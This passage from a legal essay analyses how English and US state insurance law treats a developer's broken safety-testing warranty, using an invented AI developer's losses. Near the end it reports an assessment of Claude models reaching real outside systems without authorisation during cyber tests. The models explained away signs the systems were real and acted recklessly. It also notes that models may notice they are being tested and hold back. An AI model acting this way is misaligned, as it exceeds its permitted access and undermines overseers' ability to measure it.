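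The reading of section 11 in *MOK* seems too broad to justify refusing Loss B, given the section's purpose, and a higher court might well reject it. For now, insurers can cite *MOK* as the only English judgment on the point.

### Does the promise define the risk as a whole?

If a promise to follow version 3 counts as a term defining the risk as a whole, section 11 does not apply to it, and the developer cannot recover Loss C by showing that the tests were irrelevant. The standard example of such a term is a ban on commercial use. In their 2014 report, the Commissions explained that commercial use changes the risk in general, so an insurer that priced a car for private use should not have to pay for losses that occur while it is used for hire just because the hiring did not directly cause them. They also gave the example of a ship's class, which is a rating of its construction and condition.

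The Singapore High Court was the first court to discuss the phrase, in *2025 SGHC 82* (2025), usually known as *OCBC v ArgoGlobal*. A rig had capsized while being towed from Vietnam to Taiwan, and the bank that held the mortgage claimed under a policy governed by English law. The insurers alleged breaches of several warranties. *Singapore High Court Considers Section 11 Of The Insurance Act 2015* (Anderson, 2026) says these concerned compliance with regulatory requirements and operational procedures for the tow.

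Each side called an English barrister as an expert. The insurers' expert, Steven Berry, argued that every warranty defines the risk as a whole unless it is blatantly irrelevant. The bank's expert, Guy Blackwood, who had represented MOK the year before, limited the category to warranties so fundamental and extensive that they define the risk itself, such as limits on where the rig could go or what it could do.

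The judge preferred Blackwood's narrower view and thought that, on that view, the warranties in the case did not define the whole risk. This seems right, because on Berry's view even a promise to fit a burglar alarm would define the whole risk, and section 11 would almost never apply.

The ruling has limited authority because the judge had already found that nobody had broken the warranties, and because a Singapore decision does not bind English courts. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *2026 SGCA 14* (2026) reversed the result in March because the bank had not proved that a peril of the sea caused the loss. The court expressly took no position on the meaning of "risk as a whole".

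The insurer in the invented case could compare a safety framework to a ship's class. Both set a general standard for how the insured runs its operation and influence the price of the whole policy. But the warranties in *OCBC* also required the insured to follow general rules and procedures, and the judge did not think that was enough. Version 3 also leaves much of the insured risk untouched, since tests for biological and cyber dangers do little about copyright. Commercial use of a car, by contrast, affects nearly every loss the policy covers, from theft to collisions. A court would therefore probably treat the promise as an ordinary risk-reducing term.

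An insurer could try to change this by defining the insured business as the supply of tested models, which sounds more like a limit on use. But the Commissions expected courts to ask whether a term targets particular losses or defines the contract's scope more generally, so a judge might still treat the definition as a reworded testing requirement.

### Contracting out of section 11

The surest way for an insurer to refuse Loss C is to have the developer agree in advance to a term that permits the refusal. Section 16 of the *Insurance Act 2015* lets a business accept terms that leave it worse off than section 11 would, provided that the insurer meets the transparency requirements in section 17. The insurer must take sufficient steps to draw the term to the developer's attention before the developer signs, and the term must be clear and unambiguous about its effect.

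The insurer must use clear language and, according to the *Explanatory Notes* on section 17, must also set out the term's consequences explicitly, in as much detail as that type of insured needs. A large AI developer with a broker and its own lawyers would need less explanation than a small shop. If the developer or its broker actually knew about the term, the developer cannot complain that the insurer failed to point it out, though it can still argue that the wording was unclear.

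The policy in *MOK* shows how not to write such a term. It stated that failure to comply with a warranty "will, in normal circumstances, void this insurance policy". Unusually, it was the insured, MOK, that argued these words contracted out of the Act. MOK wanted to argue that the insurers had treated the policy as valid throughout the lawsuit and so could not rely on a breach that would have made it void.

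Dias held that the sentence was only a warning because it referred to warranties in general, appeared in the cover note but not in the insurance certificate, and did not explain what counted as "normal circumstances" or what would happen in abnormal ones. She was unsure whether section 17 applies when the insured relies on a term, but if it did, the sentence was too ambiguous to satisfy it.

An effective clause for the invented policy would have to be much more explicit. It could state that the insurer will not pay for any loss that occurs while the developer is not complying with version 3, even if the non-compliance could not have increased the risk of that loss, and that this leaves the developer worse off than section 11 would. A developer that signed such a clause after taking legal advice would have little chance of recovering the $15m for Loss C.

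## How do US states treat the same breach?

In the United States, insurance contract law is mostly state law. Congress confirmed in 1945 that the states regulate insurance, and each state has its own statutes and court decisions on broken warranties. On the same facts, the invented developer's insurer might owe as little as $20m of the year's $175m under California's statute and as much as the full $175m under Nebraska's.

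State rules differ mainly in what the insurer has to show before it can refuse a claim. Under the strictest rule, it only has to show that the insured breached a warranty, while in Nebraska it also has to show that the breach contributed to the loss.

### The strict common-law rule

American courts inherited the strict rule on warranties from England. According to *Aviation Insurance Warranties & Representations*, a law review article, Lord Mansfield separated warranties from representations in 1778. If the insured did not comply strictly with a warranty, the whole contract was void, while a false representation mattered only if it was material to the risk.

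Under this rule the insurer does not have to show that the breach is connected to the loss. Once the developer released Model M without outside tests, the insurer could refuse Loss C, the $15m copyright claim, and Loss D, the $80m attack on the hospital network. If a court took "void" literally, the developer would even lose cover for Loss A, which happened in March, before any breach.

The strict rule survives mainly in marine insurance. Brody (2024) explains in *Great Lakes Insurance SE v. Raiders Retreat Realty Co., LLC* that federal maritime law and most states still require shipowners to comply strictly with their warranties, even those that have little to do with the main risk. The traditional reason is that marine insurers find it unusually hard to assess a ship themselves and have to rely on what the owner tells them.

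The marine rule depends on the type of insurance, so it does not extend to an AI developer's policy just because that insurer also has trouble inspecting the risk and cannot tell from outside whether experts tested a model before release. Outside marine insurance, many states have replaced the strict rule by statute. Where no statute applies, a court may still start from the common-law rule, although many American judges have softened it.

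### California: breach of a material term

Many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, whose rules are among the least favourable to them. Sections 440 to 449 of the *California Insurance Code*, which date from 1935, cover warranties. They are among the code's general rules on insurance contracts, so they are not limited to fire or property policies.

Under section 447, if one party violates a "material warranty or other material provision", the other may rescind, which normally means undoing the contract from the start. Under section 448, breach of an immaterial provision does not avoid the policy unless the policy says it does, so the parties can make even a trivial term decisive. A promise to test every new model for cyber dangers would very probably be material to a $200m liability policy, so it would not need such a declaration.

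None of the ten sections makes the insurer's rights depend on a link between the breach and the loss. The developer could show that the missing tests had nothing to do with copyright and still lose its cover for Loss C.

Section 449 limits the effect of a breach by an insured that acted without fraud. Such a breach "merely exonerates an insurer from the time that it occurs", which closely resembles the old English rule of discharge. The word "merely" suggests that the insured keeps its cover for earlier losses, even though section 447 refers to rescission. The insurer would therefore pay Loss A. If the first breach came on 1 April, when the developer replaced version 3 of its safety framework, the insurer would owe nothing else for the year, because the section does not provide for cover to return after the developer remedies the breach.

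California also makes it easier to create a warranty by accident. English judges have refused to read an insured's answer as a promise about the future unless the insurer asked for one clearly. In California, under section 445, a policy statement that implies an intention to do something that materially affects the risk is a warranty that it will happen. A sentence such as "We plan to have outside experts test each new model" could be enough. Developers often publish plans and goals that they describe as less than commitments, and they should be careful about letting an insurer copy them into a Californian policy.

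Two other sections give the developer some protection. Under section 443, an express warranty made when the policy begins must appear in the policy or in another document that the insured has signed and that the policy makes part of the contract. A safety framework published only on the developer's website would not qualify as a warranty. Under section 446, failing to perform a promise about the future does not avoid the policy if performance became unlawful or impossible before it was due.

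### New York: a material increase in risk

New York uses an increase-of-risk test. Under section 3106 of its Insurance Law, a breach of warranty does not defeat a claim unless it "materially increases the risk of loss, damage or injury within the coverage" (New York State Senate, *Warranty defined; effect of breach*, 2014). The section applies to insurance contracts in general, but not to marine warranties or to duties that arise after a loss, such as giving notice of it.

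An insured can be in breach without knowing it. A federal court applying New York law noted, in an opinion published on Justia, that the statute does not require intention or knowledge. A developer whose testing contractor secretly skipped half the tests could therefore be in breach.

Another sentence provides that, if a policy specifies two or more distinct kinds of loss, a breach defeats recovery only for the kinds to which the warranty relates and whose risk the breach materially increased. If the developer's policy lists copyright claims and cyberattacks separately, the insurer should have to pay Loss C. If the policy covers all "liability for harm caused by the insured's models" in a single phrase, the insurer could argue that the policy specifies only one kind of loss, and that a breach that raises the risk of cyberattacks therefore defeats every claim. A developer with a New York policy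 therefore has reason to ask the insurer to list the kinds of loss separately.

In *Anjay Corp. v Those Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's of London* (2006), the First Department of New York's Appellate Division considered a loss that had no connection to the breach. Anjay and its affiliates made jewellery at a plant in Mexico. They had warranted to their insurers that they would keep security videotapes for at least seven days or, after a loss, until the insurers' investigator had viewed them. In March 2002 an employee accidentally poured acetone into a pot of boiling water, causing an explosion and fire that destroyed gold and diamonds the companies valued at just over $1.2m. The plant later reused the tape of the room, and the insurers refused to pay.

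The trial judge ruled for the insurers without a trial, but the appeal court reversed the decision and reinstated the claim. It held that the insurer must prove that a breach was material, and that a jury ordinarily decides whether it was. The court accepted that video surveillance reduces theft, but held that this is irrelevant when cameras could not have affected the event that caused the loss. The insurers also argued that they had cared particularly about this warranty because of the companies' earlier losses. The court replied that the importance of a warranty does not establish "the materiality of a particular breach".

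That last point is nearly the opposite of *MOK*, where an English judge compared the loss with everything the insured had promised. Under *Anjay*, an insurer could not refuse to pay Loss B by relying on a monitoring duty that the developer had met. The developer could also use *Anjay* for Loss C, since tests for biological and cyber dangers are as unrelated to copied text as cameras are to acetone.

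*Anjay* is an imperfect authority because the court did not discuss an exception to section 3106. The section does not protect conduct after a loss, such as keeping a tape for the investigator.

The same court issued a ruling more favorable to insurers in June 2025, in *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's v. Itzhak Nissanoff Inc*. A diamond had gone missing while a company's security cameras were not working. The court held that the requirement to keep the cameras running was material to the risk, because the cameras "could have provided evidence as to how the missing diamond disappeared". The result seems right, since working cameras deter thieves, but the stated reason is odd because evidence gathered after a loss does not make the loss less likely. In *Anjay*, the court had dismissed a similar argument as speculation. An insurer could now argue that switching off the monitoring of AI agents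 is material simply because the logs would have shown what an agent did.

For Loss D, the insurer has to prove that skipping the cyber tests materially increased the risk of attacks using Model M, but not that the tests would have stopped this attack. The developer might answer that its own staff had run equally thorough tests before the release, and a jury would have to decide whether that was true.

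### Wisconsin: a higher risk or a contribution to the loss

Under Wisconsin's section 631.11(3), as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), an insurer can rely on a breach only if it exists at the time of the loss and either increases the risk at that time or contributes to the loss. The subsection covers warranties about future conduct and conditions that the insured must meet before a loss. Its wording is not limited to one type of insurance, but it does not apply to unpaid premiums.

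The insurer could probably refuse Loss D, because it could rely on the higher risk without proving that the missing tests led to the attack. The outcome for Loss C is less certain than in New York, because the subsection refers to "the risk" without specifying which risk and has no sentence about distinct kinds of loss. The insurer could argue that the missing cyber tests had increased the overall risk under the policy on 20 July, when the copyright claim arose. That reading would let it refuse almost any claim during a serious breach, so a court would more likely ask whether the breach increased the risk of the loss that actually happened.

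The requirement that the breach exist at the time of the loss could be worth $50m to the developer. Loss E occurred on 1 November, two months after the developer had restored version 3 and tested Model M. Under the UK Act the insurer can probably refuse to pay for it, because the attacker gained access during the breach and the Act lets insurers refuse losses "attributable" to that period. Wisconsin's subsection has no such word, so the insurer would have to persuade a court that the loss began in August, or that testing Model M later did not cure the failure to test it before release.

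All this assumes that a liability loss occurs on the date of the harm. If it occurred only when the developer had to pay, perhaps in 2029, the breach would usually be over by then and the insurer could rarely refuse the claim.

Wisconsin also generally bars an insurance contract from incorporating a provision that is not fully set out in the policy or in a document attached to it (Wis. Stat. § 631.13). If a policy merely requires compliance with "version 3 of the insured's safety framework", it might not bind the developer to anything in version 3. The insurer would have to attach the whole framework when it delivered the policy.

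An insurer that learns of a breach may also face a deadline. Once it knows enough to rescind the policy, or to raise a general defence to all claims, it has 60 days to notify the insured that it intends to do so. An insurer that learned of the breach by reading version 4 of the developer's published framework on 1 May would have until 30 June. The deadline probably does not apply to an insurer that only wants to refuse Loss D, because that is not a defence to all claims.

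### Nebraska and Texas: a contribution to the loss

Nebraska requires the most from the insurer. Under FindLaw's *Nebraska Revised Statutes Chapter 44. Insurance § 44-358* (2024), a breach of a warranty or condition frees the insurer only if it exists at the time of the loss and contributes to it. The rule covers "any contract or policy of insurance" and overrides any contrary term in the contract.

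The Nebraska Supreme Court applied this contribute-to-loss test in *Devese v. Transguard Ins. Co.* (McCormack, 2011). Stephen O'Bryant, a truck driver, had an accident policy that paid nothing for a loss while he was driving without a valid commercial licence. In April 2004 the authorities suspended his licence because he had not paid a court judgment over an earlier car accident. He died in a collision on 30 June, while his licence was still suspended, and the insurer refused to pay.

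Two lower courts sided with the insurer, but the Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back. It held that the insurer had to show the lack of a licence contributed to the crash. The insurer had presented no evidence about the cause of the crash or O'Bryant's driving ability. The court pointed out that a suspension over an unpaid debt is very different from one for dangerous driving.

The insurer had also argued that the link was obvious, because O'Bryant should not have been driving at all. The court rejected this because he had broken the condition by failing to keep his licence, not by driving. An AI insurer would have a somewhat better version of the argument if version 3 forbids release until the tests are complete. But if the tests took six weeks from 15 June, Model M would still have gone on sale two weeks before the attack on 10 August. The delay would have prevented only the copyright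 claim of 20 July, and a court that followed *Devese* would probably not treat a mere difference in timing as a contribution.

A licence is evidence that a driver is competent, much as an outside test is evidence about what a model can do. In McCormack, the court used an example from aviation and accepted that an insurer could limit its cover to qualified and medically fit pilots, but not refuse a claim merely because the proof of fitness had lapsed. For Loss D, the insurer would therefore need to show that Model M had a dangerous ability, that the missing tests would probably have led the developer to deal with it, and that the attacker used it. Otherwise, the insurer would owe the whole $80m. It would also have to pay Losses B and C, which the missing tests did not affect, and probably Loss E, because the breach had ended by then.

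Texas has a similar but much narrower test. Section 862.054, in FindLaw's *Texas Insurance Code* (2024), prevents an insurer from relying on a breach that did not contribute to the destruction of the property. It applies to fire insurance and insurance on personal property (movable goods), but not to a developer's liability policy. If a fire destroyed the servers in a developer's Texas data centre, the insurer could not refuse to pay for them because the developer had skipped a model test.

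A Texas developer might get help from the courts instead. In *Puckett v US Fire Insurance* (1984), the Texas Supreme Court held that an aviation insurer could not deny coverage because of a lapsed airworthiness certificate when the lapse had not contributed to the crash. The court relied on public policy, not on the fire statute. How far the decision applies beyond aviation is unclear, so the outcome for an AI liability policy is harder to predict in Texas than in the other states.

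### When the insurer writes the promise as an exclusion

These statutes mostly concern warranties and conditions. An insurer may try to avoid them by writing the same safety promise as an exclusion, as Columbia Casualty did in its policy for Cottage Health, or by including it in the description of what the policy covers. Whether this works depends on the state. Two aviation insurers successfully refused claims this way, one under Nebraska law and one under Wisconsin law, but Nebraska's highest court has since rejected the approach.

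In the Nebraska case *Omaha Sky Divers* (1973), a policy excluded flights by any pilot without a valid medical certificate. An accident followed a brake failure unrelated to the pilot's health. The court treated the clause as an exclusion, found that the statute did not apply, and let the insurer refuse the claim.

In 2010 the same court overruled that decision in *D & S Realty v Markel*, which concerned a clause removing cover for water damage in a building that had been empty for more than 60 days. The court held that a clause requiring the insured to avoid an increased hazard is a condition, whatever label the insurer gives it. *Devese* applied this rule to the clause on O'Bryant's licence, even though it appeared under the heading "General Exclusions and Limitations". McCormack saw no meaningful difference between excluding cover unless a condition is met and providing cover if it is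 met.

The court in the Wisconsin case took the approach that Nebraska had abandoned. David Schmutzler, the owner of Jadair, died in May 2020 when the company's Cessna crashed. Taft's *Expired Pilot Medical Certificate Results in No Insurance Coverage* reports that a mechanical failure caused the crash, but that Schmutzler had no current medical certificate. In 2023 a federal appeals court applying Wisconsin law held that the certificate requirement was an exclusion, so section 631.11(3) did not apply and the insurer owed nothing. According to the Wisconsin State Legislature's case notes, a condition removes cover that would otherwise exist, while an exclusion means the loss was never covered.

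That distinction is hard to defend where the clause depends on what the insured does during the policy. Jadair's insurer had agreed to cover the plane, and Jadair lost that cover because a document had expired. An insurer could word the same requirement either way, and the Nebraska approach at least prevents it from improving its legal position by changing a heading. Under *Jadair*, though, if a developer's Wisconsin policy excludes harm from models that outside experts have not tested, the insurer can probably refuse both C and D without proving any increase in risk.

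New York's definition of a warranty makes it harder to relabel one as something else. It covers any provision that has "the effect of requiring", as a condition of the insurer's liability, the existence of a fact that tends to reduce the risk. New York courts have applied it to protective safeguard endorsements, such as clauses requiring the policyholder to keep a burglar alarm working. The developer could argue that an exclusion for untested models has the same effect. An exclusion of all copyright claims is different because it describes a type of loss and requires nothing of the developer.

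In California an exclusion could suit the developer better than a warranty. An exclusion for untested models would remove cover for Losses C, D and probably E, which all involve Model M, but leave the cover for Model K intact. A broken warranty would end the cover for both models.

Insurers also use exclusions for failure to report a problem. Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds Notice of Impairment Exclusion Bars Coverage for Warehouse Fire* describes a case in which a city mistakenly cut the water pipe to a warehouse's sprinklers. The policy excluded fire losses if the insured knew that a safeguard was impaired and did not tell the insurer. After a fire, the court enforced the exclusion because the owners had known about the impairment and had not reported it. An AI insurer could write a similar exclusion for attacks that happen while the developer knows its monitoring is down and has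 not told the insurer. The developer could comply with this more easily than with a duty never to let the monitoring fail.

### *Great Lakes v Raiders*

A dispute about a grounded yacht shows how much can depend on the choice of law. Great Lakes, a German insurer headquartered in the United Kingdom, had insured the yacht for up to $550,000. Its owner was Raiders Retreat Realty, a Pennsylvania company. Under the policy, federal maritime law governed disputes, and New York law applied where there was no settled maritime rule.

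Raiders had warranted that it would keep the yacht's fire-extinguishing equipment in good working order, including "certification/tagging and recharging as necessary". A 2016 survey found that the inspection tags had expired and recommended servicing the built-in fire system. The owner then signed a letter certifying that he had complied with the survey's recommendations.

In June 2019 the yacht ran aground near Fort Lauderdale, Florida. There was no fire. Great Lakes investigated and found that the tags on two fire extinguishers and the built-in fire system had expired in May 2015. It refused to pay and asked a federal court in Pennsylvania to declare the policy void. Raiders responded with claims under Pennsylvania law, including one for bad faith.

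The trial court applied the New York clause and dismissed the Pennsylvania claims. In 2022 an appeals court disagreed, holding that the clause might have to give way to a strong public policy of Pennsylvania. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 21 February 2024. It held that courts should presume choice-of-law clauses in maritime contracts are enforceable. A court can disregard such a clause if the chosen law would contravene a federal statute or conflict with an established federal maritime policy, or if the parties had no reasonable basis for choosing it, but not because the chosen law conflicts with a state's public policy.

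Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that shipping crosses many borders and that choice-of-law clauses tell the parties in advance which rules will apply. He added that the presumption that these clauses are enforceable would have little effect if 50 states could override it. Raiders had relied on *Wilburn Boat*, a 1955 decision that applied state law to a warranty in a marine policy. Kavanaugh answered that *Wilburn Boat* did not involve a choice-of-law clause and used state law only to fill a gap in federal maritime law.

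The Supreme Court sent the case back to Brody to decide whether Great Lakes had to pay, and she ruled for the insurer in July 2024. Raiders argued that its extinguishers worked and that the policy required new tags only "as necessary". Brody replied that tags which had expired four years earlier plainly needed renewing, especially after the survey had called for yearly checks. Raiders also argued that nobody could certify the built-in system because it was obsolete. She rejected this too, adding that breaching a marine warranty can defeat cover even when compliance is impossible.

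New York's increase-of-risk test did not help Raiders because section 3106 keeps the strict rule for marine warranties. The policy provided that a breach of warranty would void it from inception, and Brody held that the policy was void. Raiders lost its entire claim for the grounding because of an out-of-date tag on fire equipment that had not been used.

Florida law could have led to a different result. Claims Journal's *Fla. ‘Anti-Technical’ Statute Bars Insurer from Denying Claim for Sunken Yacht* (2023) describes a yacht that sank in Hurricane Irma and whose owner had broken a warranty to employ a full-time captain. A federal appeals court held that a Florida statute prevented the insurer, Travelers, from refusing the $2m claim solely because of that breach. Other marine insurers have since tried to use New York law, as Great Lakes did. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the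 Southern District of Florida (2025), an insurer cited fire-equipment and survey warranties after a yacht hit a submerged rock near Pompano Beach.

### Which state's law would govern an AI policy?

*Great Lakes* does not settle the question for AI developers, because the Supreme Court based its rule on federal maritime law, and few AI liability policies would count as maritime contracts. Even if a court enforced a New York choice-of-law clause in an AI policy, the developer would normally have the protection of section 3106, which Raiders lacked because its policy was marine insurance.

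For other contracts, many states follow section 187 of the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars. A court enforces the parties' choice of law unless, among other things, it conflicts with a fundamental policy of a state with a materially greater interest in the issue. Raiders wanted this exception, but the Supreme Court rejected it for maritime cases, partly because it had developed in disputes between states. The exception remains available in ordinary insurance disputes.

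Suppose a developer based in Nebraska has an insurance policy that selects New York law. For Loss D, New York would let the insurer rely on a material increase in risk, while Nebraska would require proof that the missing tests contributed to the attack. The developer could point out that Nebraska's legislature made its rule override anything in the insurance policy, which is good evidence that the rule is a fundamental policy of the state. The insurer would reply that New York also protects insureds from technical breaches but uses a different test. The developer's argument would be stronger if the insurance policy selected the law of a state that still used the strict rule.

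A California developer would want the clause choosing New York law, because New York law protects it better on this point than California's own code. A court would therefore have little reason to override the parties' choice for the developer's sake. New York's courts would probably enforce the clause anyway, because a state statute lets parties to most contracts worth at least $250,000 choose New York law even if they have no connection with the state.

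If the policy has no choice-of-law clause, courts usually apply the law of the state most closely connected with the contract. For liability insurance, the location of the risk often matters most, but people use an AI model in many places at once. New York judges faced a similar problem in the *Foster Wheeler* litigation, which involved an industrial company facing asbestos claims in many states, and used the insured's home state as a substitute for the location of the risk. Under that approach, California's rules would apply to a San Francisco developer whose policy has no such clause, and the developer could lose the $15m for Loss C.

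### Surplus lines and the Bermuda form

A large AI risk might be insured in the surplus-lines market, where many unusual risks go. Insurers in this market can sell cover through specially licensed brokers without holding a licence in the buyer's state. Regulators generally do not approve these insurers' policy wordings or prices in advance, so an insurer can write its own safety warranty. If the insurer becomes insolvent, the state's guaranty fund, which pays some claims against insolvent licensed insurers, usually does not cover its policyholders.

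A state's warranty statute can apply to a surplus-lines policy. The insurers in both *Anjay* and *Nissanoff* were Lloyd's underwriters, who normally sell in New York through the surplus-lines market, and the court applied New York's section 3106 in each case. Nebraska's phrase "any contract or policy of insurance" is also broad enough to include such a policy. But Florida exempts surplus lines from most of the insurance code chapter that contains the statute used against Travelers. A developer therefore needs to check whether a protective statute covers both its type of insurer and its type of insurance.

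For the largest sums, a developer might buy cover on the Bermuda form. ACE and XL, two insurers founded by large US companies in the mid-1980s, developed this wording when liability cover was scarce, much as cover for frontier AI is now. Companies typically use it for insurance that pays only after the limits of their other policies are used up. Disputes usually go to private arbitration in London, under a modified version of New York law.

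The standard clause modifies its choice of New York law in two ways that matter for a safety warranty. It excludes New York's regulation of insurers that do business in the state, and it adopts the rest of New York law except where that law is inconsistent with the policy. An insurer could argue that section 3106 is part of the excluded regulation. The developer has a good reply, since the section governs the effect of contracts, not how insurers run their business. But if the policy provides that any breach defeats a claim, whether or not it increases the risk, the insurer can argue that section 3106 is inconsistent with the policy and so does not apply. If that argument succeeds, the developer will have agreed to something close to the strict common-law rule.

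The form also requires arbitrators to read the policy even-handedly, without favouring the insured where the wording is unclear. The invented developer would therefore lose one of its better arguments about Loss B, that an ambiguous promise to "maintain" version 3 refers to the practices and not the document. Arbitration awards are usually confidential, so there are few published decisions to help predict how a tribunal would deal with either point.

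The table covers a case in which the testing promise is a valid warranty in a liability policy and the developer broke it by releasing Model M.

| Rule | What someone has to prove | Loss C: $15m copyright claim | Loss D: $80m hospital attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict common-law rule | Insurer: the breach | Insurer refuses | Insurer refuses |
| California, sections 440 to 449 | Insurer, probably: the breach, and that the term was material or that the policy made it decisive | Insurer probably refuses | Insurer refuses |
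| New York, section 3106 | Insurer: a material increase in risk | Insurer probably pays, especially if the policy lists copyright separately | Insurer probably refuses |
| Wisconsin, section 631.11(3) | Insurer, probably: a breach at the time of the loss that increased the risk or contributed to the loss | Insurer probably pays, though the wording leaves room for argument | Insurer probably refuses |
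| Nebraska, section 44-358 | Insurer: a breach at the time of the loss that contributed to it | Insurer pays | Insurer pays unless it proves that the missing tests contributed |
| Texas, section 862.054 | Not applicable to liability insurance | Depends on how far *Puckett* reaches | Depends on how far *Puckett* reaches |
| Bermuda form | Depends on whether section 3106 survives the policy's changes to New York law | Insurer pays if it survives, and may refuse if not | Insurer probably refuses |

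## How could anyone show that a dropped safeguard led to a loss?

For Loss D, the $80m attack on a hospital network with Model M, the best proof would be a reconstruction of events that covers what the outside tests would have found, what the developer would have done about it, and whether that would have stopped this attacker. Statistics about other developers would probably not be enough, even if they existed.

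### Three questions about Loss D

In rough terms, the question under UK law is whether dropping the tests could have raised the risk of such an attack. Under New York law, it is whether dropping them materially raised that risk, and under Nebraska law, it is whether dropping them helped cause this particular attack.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer like this one has a 4% chance each year of a loss like D if it runs external cyber tests, and a 6% chance if it does not. The lapse could then have raised the risk, because on average it does. It was probably also material, because two extra percentage points on an $80m loss add $1.6m a year to the insurer's expected payout, on a policy with a $10m premium.

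But neither answer shows that the lapse made a difference on 10 August. If 100 such developers all went a year without the tests, on average six would suffer a loss like D. If they had all run the tests, four would have. The tests would have prevented two of the six losses, so if we know nothing else about the six, there is a one-in-three chance that the tests would have prevented any particular one. Civil courts generally require a party to show that its account is more likely than not to be true, so an insurer that had to prove the link would fail.

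The general formula uses the relative risk (RR), which is the risk without the safeguard divided by the risk with it:

Probability that the lapse made the difference = (RR − 1) / RR

Here the relative risk is 6/4, or 1.5, so the formula gives 0.5/1.5, or one third. The result exceeds one half only when the relative risk is above 2. With a 4% risk for developers that test, the risk for those that don't would have to be above 8%.

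The word "contributes" in Nebraska's statute may set a slightly lower standard for causation. If the attacker would have broken in even if the tests had been run, but would have done less damage, a court could still find that the missing tests contributed to the loss.

### What the formula assumes

One third is an exact answer only if the tests never cause a loss; otherwise it is a minimum. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who takes an aspirin and loses her headache. In a large trial, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without. The probability that the aspirin cured Ann is then at least 60%, but it could be as high as 100%, because no trial can show what would have happened to the same person both with and without the pill.

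For Loss D, the same method gives a range from one third to certainty. A test could cause a loss if, for example, a clean result persuaded the developer to relax its filters. If tests prevented four of the six losses but led to two others, the total would still fall from six to four, but the chance that tests would have prevented any one of the six would be two thirds. That much harm from testing seems unlikely, but the totals alone cannot rule it out. A relative risk below 2 therefore leaves open whether the lapse probably made a difference, so whoever has the burden of proof loses.

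The formula also requires that the relative risk measure only the effect of the tests. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for US judges, describes an invented study in which drinkers get emphysema twice as often as non-drinkers. The drinkers also smoke more, and the difference disappears once the researchers compare smokers only with other smokers. Developers that drop outside tests may likewise spend less on monitoring, and an insurer that compared them with more careful developers could blame the missing tests for losses that poor monitoring caused.

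The cases behind the figure must also resemble the one in court. Green and colleagues point out that a study of people who smoked half a pack a day for 20 years does not give the risk for someone who smoked two packs a day for 30. Similarly, claims against companies that sell customer-service chatbots would be a poor guide to the effect of testing a frontier model.

The amount of data is also a problem. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes a stricter proposal, under which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk should be above 2, not just the best estimate. Suppose an insurer had records of a combined 100 years of business by developers that tested, with four losses, and another 100 by developers that did not, with six. The confidence interval for the relative risk without testing would run from about 0.4 to 5.2, so the data would be compatible with testing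 more than doubling the risk or cutting it by four fifths. Collecting even that much data from a dozen frontier developers would take nearly 17 years.

US courts disagree about how to use the threshold. According to Green and colleagues, some treat a relative risk above 2 as enough to let a jury decide that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. Some require it, while others accept a lower figure with further evidence. The UK Supreme Court discussed a "doubles-the-risk" test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a case about toxic exposure. Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, note that the judges expressed differing views and did not need to settle the point. An English court could face the same question in an insurance case if the policy itself required a causal link, as the City of Hamilton's cyber policy did.

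### Evidence about this particular attack

Facts about the case can change the answer that the average gives. Suppose that one model in five is very good at hacking. For those models, outside tests cut the yearly chance of a loss like D from 18% to 8%. For the rest, the chance is 3% with or without tests. The averages are still 6% without tests and 4% with them. If Model M belongs to the first group, the relative risk is 2.25 and the probability that the lapse made the difference is 56%, but if it belongs to the second, that probability is zero.

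The invented developer had outside experts test Model M in September, so a court would have some evidence of which group it belongs to. Those results are also the best existing guide to what the tests would have found in June. However, the developer may have changed the model in between, and testers who had heard about the August attack would know where to look. Running the old test plan on a saved copy of the June version would give better evidence. The earlier results for Model K would help show how thorough the testers usually were.

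A clean result on a cyber test would help the developer but might not be conclusive. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, warned that the company's alignment assessment might be less sensitive because models can notice that they are being tested. That warning was about how a model chooses to behave. A cyber test measures what a model can do, but it would also be less sensitive if the model held back.

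The insurer then has to show what the developer would have done with a bad result. If version 3 barred release until the developer had fixed any serious danger, the insurer has a strong case. If version 3 only required a published warning, Model M would have gone on sale anyway, and the warning would not have deterred a criminal. Internal emails, minutes of release meetings and the developer's response to earlier test results could show whether it was more likely to have held the model back or released it with a warning.

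Finally, the developer's response must be one that would have stopped this attacker. The developer's logs should contain the attacker's requests, and the hospital's should show which steps worked. The missing cyber tests probably mattered if Model M found an unknown flaw in the hospital's software, but hardly mattered if the attacker used it only to write a convincing email, which many other models could have written. Green and colleagues note that courts may not need scientific evidence of causation where the mechanism is well understood, as with many traumatic injuries. A cyberattack with good logs is more like those injuries than like a cancer that appears decades after an exposure.

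The insurer's case depends on all three steps being true. If each step is 75% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 42%. A judge who ruled on the steps one at a time could still find each one proved and accept the whole chain, so the developer's lawyers should ask the court to consider them together.

### What one developer's account contains

The most detailed public account of causation in an AI incident is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during the company's cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. The tests ran without the cyberattack safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models, as is standard for such tests.

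Anthropic called the configuration error the proximate cause and said the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also blamed the models' behaviour, saying that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and that they pursued their task recklessly.

An insurer that finds one cause of a loss should not ignore a second. Dawid and colleagues point out that an event can have several causes, each necessary for it to happen, so the probabilities that each was a cause can add up to more than 100%. If a policy excludes losses for which a lapse was "the root cause", the insurer and the developer may dispute which cause counts as the root.

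Anthropic also reported something close to a dropped safeguard. It trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, and released the one that had not practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task. Staff found that version more usable, there was weak evidence that the extra training made models lazy, and the difference in alignment scores was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out this training a mistake that "likely did contribute to it being unusually misaligned relative to more recent models".

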